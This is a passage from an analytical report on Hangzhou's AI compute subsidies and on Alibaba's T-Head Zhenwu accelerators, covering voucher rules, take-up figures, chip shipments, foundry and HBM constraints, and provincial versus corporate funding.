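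Binjiang district loosened its wording on public computing power before it adopted the policy. The draft called for 500P on a "full-stack self-controlled" technical route, meaning Chinese technology from the chip up to the software. (Chinese officials often count in P, or PFLOPS, and 1,000P make one EFLOPS.) The final version calls for more than 500P of public computing power that the district can allocate to users, and 1,000P if possible. It doesn't mention self-controlled technology, so the district could meet the target with foreign chips. The district gave no reason for the change.

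The centre opened with 40P and planned to grow to 100P. Even 1,000P would be only 2% of the 50 EFLOPS that Hangzhou wanted by the end of 2025, if both totals use the same number format. The district subsidy is of limited use to large customers because a company can't claim district and city money for the same project. Once a contract exceeds about 3.3 million yuan, the city's 30% is worth more than the district's capped 50%.

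In 2026 the newer subsidies favoured Alibaba. In March Binjiang published ten measures for "one-person companies", very small businesses that use AI for work staff would otherwise do. *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵* (孟, 肖 and 涂, 2026) reported in October that the measures include a 60% subsidy for computing power. The district set up a "token zone" with Alibaba Cloud and pays the subsidy automatically, as credit in the company's cloud account. Computing power makes up almost 90% of operating costs at one recipient, an eight-person video company. Another, which sells software for writing tenders, received its first credit, just over 20,000 yuan, that month.

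The report on the scheme mentions no requirement for domestic chips. Customers in the token zone pay to use a model, and Alibaba Cloud decides which accelerators run it. The subsidy reaches a Chinese chip designer only if Alibaba Cloud chooses Chinese chips, whether its own or another company's.

The 60% subsidy very strongly favours Alibaba Cloud. A rival outside the scheme would have to charge 60% less than Alibaba Cloud to match its net price, or 43% less if its customers could get the city's 30% voucher. The district has also worked with other platforms, though 孟 and colleagues name only Alibaba Cloud. After companies asked for a wider choice, the economy bureau said it planned to bring in more mainstream models.

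Hangzhou's talent service centre began a smaller pilot with Alibaba's Qwen models in September. People working in 35 start-up parks for university students and graduates could each collect one card worth 500 yuan of AI use, while supplies lasted. 张 (2026), in *免费发放Token卡 这笔“AI水电费”杭州为你买单*, quotes the centre as saying it would consider extending the pilot. Here too, recipients choose how to use the model but not which chip it runs on.

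This shift makes sense for small companies, few of which want to rent and configure a server. But the 2024 vouchers worked by influencing customers as they compared a domestic contract with a foreign one, and customers no longer make that comparison. To keep favouring Chinese chips, the city would have to ask cloud companies what hardware they use and pay them accordingly.

### How much money has gone out?

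Hangzhou has published a subsidy ceiling of 250 million yuan a year, which could support 833 million yuan of domestic contracts at the full 30% rate, or 1.25 billion yuan at 20%. If every recipient claimed 8 million yuan, the money would run out after 31 companies. The city has not published how much it has paid in total, or how the payments divide between domestic and other compute.

The best evidence of take-up comes from Xihu district. *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌* (项, 胡 and 郑, 2026) reports that the district has paid companies 16.6 million yuan in compute subsidies since 2024, in 75 cases, an average of about 221,000 yuan each. One company, which develops a weather-forecasting model, received 1.47 million yuan in 2025, almost 9% of the total. The district also paid 26.85 million yuan for compute vouchers for open-source AI communities, more than the 75 company subsidies combined. The communities it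 supports include ModelScope, a model-sharing site founded by Alibaba.

Xihu's compute subsidies may well have helped individual start-ups, but they are too small to explain the growth of the district's AI industry. The same article presents them as solid support for Xihu's AI revenue, which reached 91.8 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026, up 27.2%. The compute subsidies equal less than 0.02% of that revenue. Xihu paid out more than 300 million yuan in AI subsidies of all kinds in 2026, which could have had more effect, but the article gives no breakdown.

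No total is available for Binjiang's chip subsidies. The district's general economic policy for 2025 budgeted 1.82 billion yuan for science, technology and talent, and 11.04 billion across seven policy areas that also include schools, health and roads, but it has no separate line for chips. Subsidies under the tape-out rule might have supported dozens of designs or very few.

Investment funds could be much larger. Hangzhou's April draft sets a goal of 100 billion yuan for AI, which is the combined size of the funds that the city's own funds help to raise from private investors and banks. The figure is a fundraising target, so it includes money not yet invested, and it covers software and robots as well as chips. No public account shows how much reached chip designers. Binjiang's 2025 policy lists district funds for medical devices, zero-magnetic-field equipment, industrial parks and returning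 talent, among others, but none specifically for chips.

Hangzhou also subsidises interest on loans to data-centre builders. For approved projects of at least 50 million yuan, the city can pay up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest, but no more than half of it, with a limit of 10 million yuan a year for each company. At 1.5 points, a company reaches the limit with a loan of 667 million yuan. The 2024 measures do not make the subsidy conditional on using domestic chips, so a builder can spend the loan on Nvidia servers if it can get them.

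No published evaluation compares subsidised companies with similar unsubsidised ones, or checks whether vouchers led anyone to switch to Chinese chips. Such a study would be feasible because Hangzhou's economy bureau, which handles the claims, needs to know what hardware each customer rented in order to apply the right rate.

### Progress towards 70 EFLOPS

Hangzhou had 25 EFLOPS of AI computing power when it set its 2025 target of 50, according to Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025). In February 2026 the city set a goal of more than 70 EFLOPS for the year, as GMT8 Press' *Hangzhou* (2026) reported. If the city met the first target, it needed to add more than 40% to meet the second. But no figure published by early December shows whether it reached 50 or how close it is to 70. The second goal may also be broader, because the English report describes it as "overall"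 computing power, which could include ordinary servers. Neither goal specifies the number format used to measure computing power or a share for domestic chips.

The most recent figure covers only part of the supply. The city's platform for allocating computing power, which opened in March 2025, has more than 13,000P (13 EFLOPS) connected to it, according to 窦's *算力超市，让用户省钱又省心* (2026), a People's Daily report from 2 December. Customers can choose from over 20 types of accelerator card at prices the operator puts at 10–15% below the market, before any voucher. More than 400 users have registered, and the platform has served over 130 smaller companies. The report doesn't say how many of the cards are Chinese or whether all are in Hangzhou, so the 13 EFLOPS can't simply count towards the 70 EFLOPS.

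Demand on the platform has grown faster than supply, yet its operator also says that some computing centres in China run at less than half of their capacity. Li Huan, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, attributes this to a mismatch in which some places have plenty of users but too little electricity and too few high-performance chips, while others built data centres without securing customers, network connections or technical support. In cities with underused data centres, a voucher that brings in customers can help more than adding servers. Hangzhou has many AI companies and looks more like the places that are short of chips, so a voucher there mostly helps its holder compete for scarce supply.

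## What have T-Head and other local designers delivered, and what did the province contribute?

T-Head had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu AI accelerators by April 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong*. Chinese companies together shipped 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's column *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026). T-Head's total is cumulative, so the two figures don't give its market share, but they show that it is among China's larger suppliers.

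Zhejiang's contribution is much harder to find. T-Head has its headquarters in Shanghai, its capital comes from Alibaba, and state telecom operators have installed its chips in Guangdong and Qinghai.

### From the Hanguang 800 to the V900

Alibaba created T-Head in 2018 by merging the chip team of its research institute, DAMO Academy, with C-Sky Microsystems, a Hangzhou chip designer it had bought that year. T-Head's first AI chip, the Hanguang 800, followed in September 2019. It was built for inference and could not train models.

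The Zhenwu chips do both. The first, the 810E, was already in wide use when T-Head officially launched it in January 2026. TechNode (2026) reported clusters of 10,000 cards on Alibaba Cloud and more than 400 customers, including the power company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng. Caixin Global (2026) reported that demand had exceeded supply over the previous year. T-Head announced the M890 in May and the V900 on 22 September, at Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou.

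| Chip | Announced | Memory | Bandwidth between chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | January 2026 | 96 GB (HBM2e) | 700 GB/s | In use in large clusters |
| Zhenwu M890 | May 2026 | 144 GB (HBM) | 800 GB/s | On sale in multi-chip servers |
| Zhenwu V900 | September 2026 | 216 GB | 1,200 GB/s | Mass production due in the first quarter of 2027 |

Memory and bandwidth matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Engineers split it across many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. More memory per chip lets engineers split the model into fewer pieces, and faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other's results.

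T-Head says the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E, and the V900 three times that of the M890. That would make the V900 nine times as fast as the 810E, with only 2.25 times the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth between chips. Some of the gain may come from the V900's native support for 8-bit and 4-bit formats, since a chip can usually do more calculations per second on shorter numbers. Neither *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026) nor *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026) gives the V900's speed in any format, so it is hard to compare with Nvidia's chips. Industry sources cited by TechNode put the 810E roughly level with Nvidia's H20.

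Alibaba Cloud calls the V900 the most powerful AI chip designed in China, 凤凰网's *中国最强自研AI芯片来了* (2026) reported in November. The company also says a single cluster can grow to 500,000 V900s, the design limit of a new network. That is almost as many accelerators as T-Head had shipped in total by April.

The production date is ambitious too. In May T-Head planned the V900 for the third quarter of 2027 and a successor, the J900, for a year later, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. By September it had moved the V900 forward two quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Yet on 20 August Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, still expected T-Head's next chip to tape out later in the year, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). If that chip is the V900, as seems likely, T-Head has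 little more than seven months from that day to tape out the design, test the first chips and start volume production. A serious error found in testing would probably make it miss the first-quarter date.

### How many are installed, and who uses them?

T-Head has not updated its published shipment total since the spring. In July it again reported more than 560,000 chips, according to IT之家's *阿里平头哥真武 AI 芯片累计出货超 56 万片，开源 T-Head SAIL 软件栈* (2026). Its output since April, which probably includes most M890s, is therefore unknown. Eddie Wu has said only that yearly shipments will rise substantially.

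In May more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards were running on Alibaba's public cloud, where outside companies rent computing power, according to *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026), which cites Alibaba's financial report. That is at least 18% of the shipments up to April. The rest could be in Alibaba's internal systems, in customers' own data centres or still in warehouses. Eddie Wu has said that more than 60% of the T-Head chips inside Alibaba Cloud serve external clients. This is evidence that Alibaba is not the only user, but the number of chips serving external clients can't be calculated without the total inside Alibaba Cloud.

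More than 650 companies had used Zhenwu chips by early August, up from about 400 in January. In May, over 30 carmakers and autonomous-driving companies were using them to develop driving software. These totals don't measure how much each customer used, which may range from a few cards rented for a week to thousands rented for a year.

The largest documented installation outside Alibaba's own cloud is in Shaoguan, Guangdong. Alibaba and the state operator China Telecom opened a data centre there with 10,000 Zhenwu chips and expect to expand it to 100,000, Quartz reports. China Unicom, another state operator, has put T-Head chips in a data centre in Xining, in the western province of Qinghai, alongside chips from the Shanghai designers MetaX and Biren.

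T-Head has also tried to make its chips easier to adopt. In July it open-sourced SAIL, the software that connects AI programs to Zhenwu hardware. T-Head says SAIL is compatible with mainstream AI software, which would spare customers much of the code rewriting usually needed to switch from Nvidia. Open code also lets outside engineers find and fix problems.

The best test of the software is inside Alibaba. On 19 November Eddie Wu said the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, was training its next model on T-Head chips. Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and Chinese accelerators are still used mostly for inference and for fine-tuning existing models. Success would meet the aim of the province's chip–model linkage programme, though the chip designers and model developers both work for Alibaba.

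Hangzhou's model developers don't necessarily buy from chip designers with roots in the city. DeepSeek, Hangzhou's best-known AI start-up, has chosen Huawei instead. On 30 September it released six software components for Huawei's Ascend chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is willing to pay twice as much for Huawei's cards to be sure of getting them, according to 虎嗅网's column.

### Who manufactures the chips?

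Unnamed people in a 2025 press report said that TSMC made an earlier Alibaba AI processor but a Chinese company makes the newer one. The report survives in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a defence forum discussion, so it is weak evidence by itself. TrendForce relayed a report that T-Head's "PPU" uses a domestic 7 nm process. The PPU is almost certainly the same chip as the 810E, since both have 96 GB of HBM2e and 700 GB/s.

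The manufacturer is unconfirmed. SMIC is the obvious candidate, since MERICS says all Chinese AI chip companies depend on its capacity. SMIC says it does not make GPUs or other main AI chips, only supporting parts such as power-management chips. But it is under American restrictions and has good reason not to advertise such orders, so its statement doesn't settle the question.

Advanced chipmaking capacity in China is very short, whichever company manufactures the V900. 郑 (2026) reported in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, an article for the business newspaper Economic Observer, that SMIC's factories were 97.3% full in the third quarter. The company had cut back on engineering and research wafers to fill urgent orders. Analyst Lin Meibing told the newspaper that customers had already taken nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that significant new capacity would not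 arrive until the second half. The V900 is due to enter production before then. Unless T-Head has reserved extra wafers, each wafer it uses for the V900 leaves one fewer for its older chips.

Defects reduce output further. A wafer holds fewer large chips than small ones, and a single flaw is more likely to ruin a large one. Goldman Sachs assumes that SMIC's yield (the share of chips that work) at advanced nodes is 23% in 2026 and will reach 50% by 2030. That increase would more than double the number of working chips from the same wafers. Designers can also sell some flawed chips as slower models by switching off the damaged parts.

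T-Head should still do better than most of its rivals. A supply-chain source told 郑 that Huawei would deliver the most Chinese accelerators in 2027 and T-Head the second most, with the rest spread among many companies. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a columnist's estimate, gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and the Beijing designer Cambricon 11%, which leaves at most 46% for T-Head and everyone else. SMIC gives priority to customers with long-standing commitments, and with Alibaba's money T-Head can sign a long contract much more easily than a start-up can.

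American rules mean that producing the accelerators abroad is no longer a realistic alternative. Limited capacity also holds back Alibaba's general-purpose processors, the XuanTie chips developed by DAMO Academy. In March, TrendForce (2026) relayed analysts' view that Alibaba could not greatly increase XuanTie production. These chips cannot replace the Zhenwu in any case, because they are designed for general server work rather than the mass calculations of a large model.

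### Memory may be the tighter limit

Lin considers HBM a more serious bottleneck than advanced manufacturing. Foreign producers have sold almost all of their 2027 output of HBM3E, a recent generation, to Nvidia and cloud companies outside China, and supplies of the older HBM3 are shrinking. American controls also restrict sales to China. The 810E uses HBM2e, which is older still. T-Head's supplier is not publicly known, and the launch reports for the V900 don't specify its type of memory.

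*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by late November. Huawei ships memory under its own name, but the source of that memory is unknown. According to 虎嗅网's *长鑫科技G5宣布量产，看点何在？* (2026), CXMT, China's main maker of working memory for computers and phones, had reached only trial production of HBM3E in September, and this had not been officially confirmed.

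Alibaba is CXMT's largest industry investor, according to DIGITIMES's *Alibaba builds three-layer AI empire across chips, memory and models* (2026). The stake could help T-Head obtain HBM once CXMT has some to sell, although it does not guarantee priority.

The shortage makes the V900 more attractive, if T-Head's performance claims hold. The memory for 100,000 810Es would be enough for only about 44,000 V900s, but at nine times the speed, these would do about four times as much calculation. This assumes that both chips can use the same kind of memory, which they may not.

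Alibaba Cloud calls the Shaoguan cluster "fully domestic". If its chips carry HBM2e, as the 810E does, the memory almost certainly came from abroad, because no Chinese company was making HBM in quantity. The label is more plausible for where the chips were designed and made than for all their components. Hangzhou's voucher rules also leave unclear whether a chip with foreign memory counts as domestic.

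### Alibaba's money and Zhejiang's

T-Head more than tripled its registered capital in June 2026, from 300 million to 1 billion yuan. Cao (2026) reported the increase in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, and Hsiao (2026) did so in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples registered capital amid AI push* for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. Registered capital is the money a company's owners commit to put in. It doesn't measure T-Head's research spending, which is probably far higher.

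Cao describes T-Head as headquartered in Shanghai, and Chinese districts normally subsidise companies that are registered and pay taxes within their borders. T-Head could still qualify in Zhejiang through a subsidiary or an office in Hangzhou. The accounts of its capital increase and planned listing describe money from Alibaba and mention no grant, land, research project or government order from the province. News about a listing seldom covers local subsidies, so this is only weak evidence that T-Head received no provincial support.

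Even generous government support would be small compared with Alibaba's. If a T-Head subsidiary received Binjiang's maximum tape-out subsidy of 20 million yuan and the maximum joint grant of 30 million yuan for a major research project, the total of 50 million yuan would be about 7% of the June capital increase. Alibaba's revenue from AI products reached 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter to September. At that rate, it took about 31 hours to bring in 250 million yuan, Hangzhou's entire yearly voucher budget.

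T-Head may benefit even more from Alibaba's orders than from its capital. Alibaba Cloud's cloud and computing revenue grew by 53% in the same quarter, and it can install Zhenwu cards by the tens of thousands. It plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). The company can also test each chip on its own models before selling it to others. No provincial programme offers chip designers comparable orders or testing.

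Outsiders can't tell whether T-Head would survive without its parent, Alibaba. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, noted that T-Head's profitability is hard to assess because it delivers most of its computing power through Alibaba's cloud services. Alibaba also doesn't report T-Head's share of its AI revenue, some of which comes from models that run on Nvidia hardware.

T-Head's planned Hong Kong listing could provide the first solid figure for its public support. T-Head applied confidentially to list on 11 September, and Alibaba disclosed the application on 10 November. The exchange has cleared Alibaba to spin the unit off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026), but T-Head will remain a subsidiary. Companies that list in Hong Kong normally publish several years of accounts, including government grants, and describe their dependence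 on major customers and suppliers. T-Head's prospectus may not, however, show how much support came from Zhejiang, Shanghai and the central government separately.

Beijing's contribution is easier to identify than Zhejiang's. The Decoder reported that the national security review cleared at least one Alibaba chip for sensitive sectors. Quartz reports that Beijing told Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and barred foreign AI chips from data-centre projects with any state funding. These decisions removed T-Head's strongest competitor from much of the market, which helped it much more than Hangzhou's vouchers did.

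Zhejiang's more plausible contribution is indirect. Some of its local compute subsidies go to Alibaba Cloud, which may run the subsidised services on Zhenwu chips. The size of this effect is unknown. Alibaba would have needed accelerators for its cloud business anyway, and it was developing them years before Hangzhou introduced its current vouchers.

### Sunrise and Zhonghao Xinying

Sunrise, a smaller Zhejiang-based designer of GPUs for inference, has a more visible connection with Hangzhou's government. It was the large-chip unit of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, until SenseTime spun it off at the end of 2024. At a city AI summit on 28 February 2026, Sunrise signed an agreement for an R&D project on GPUs and inference chips, the only one of the 12 projects signed that day dedicated to inference GPUs, according to Li in *Hangzhou signs US$3.7b AI GPU deal*.

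The 25.5 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) figure is the planned investment in all 12 projects. Li gives no amount for Sunrise and doesn't say how much of the total is public money. Signed totals at Chinese investment events usually include the companies' own planned spending, often over several years, so the figure can't be treated as a grant. But the agreement shows that the city backs Sunrise politically, and it may bring land, office space or investment later.

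Sunrise's deliveries are also uncertain. The company and local authorities say it has supplied chips on the scale of ten thousand cards, but Li found no independent confirmation. Even if the claim is true and means roughly 10,000 cards, that would be less than 2% of T-Head's shipments by April.

Zhonghao Xinying, a Hangzhou start-up, has announced a chip called the GPTPU, which MERICS describes as modelled on Google's TPU, a processor designed specifically for AI. Such chips are less flexible than GPUs but do the calculations common in AI models more efficiently. Developers who wrote their software for Nvidia's GPUs may have to change more of it to use them. MERICS covers only the chip's announcement and gives no figures for production, customers or local funding.

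Small designers like these probably need provincial help more than T-Head does. A 20 million yuan subsidy can make a start-up's first tape-out affordable, but it can't secure foundry capacity. According to 虎嗅网's column, late entrants' tape-outs have been repeatedly postponed because established customers hold the long contracts. For Sunrise and Zhonghao Xinying, a provincial official's help in negotiating wafer supply with a foundry might be worth more than a higher subsidy rate.
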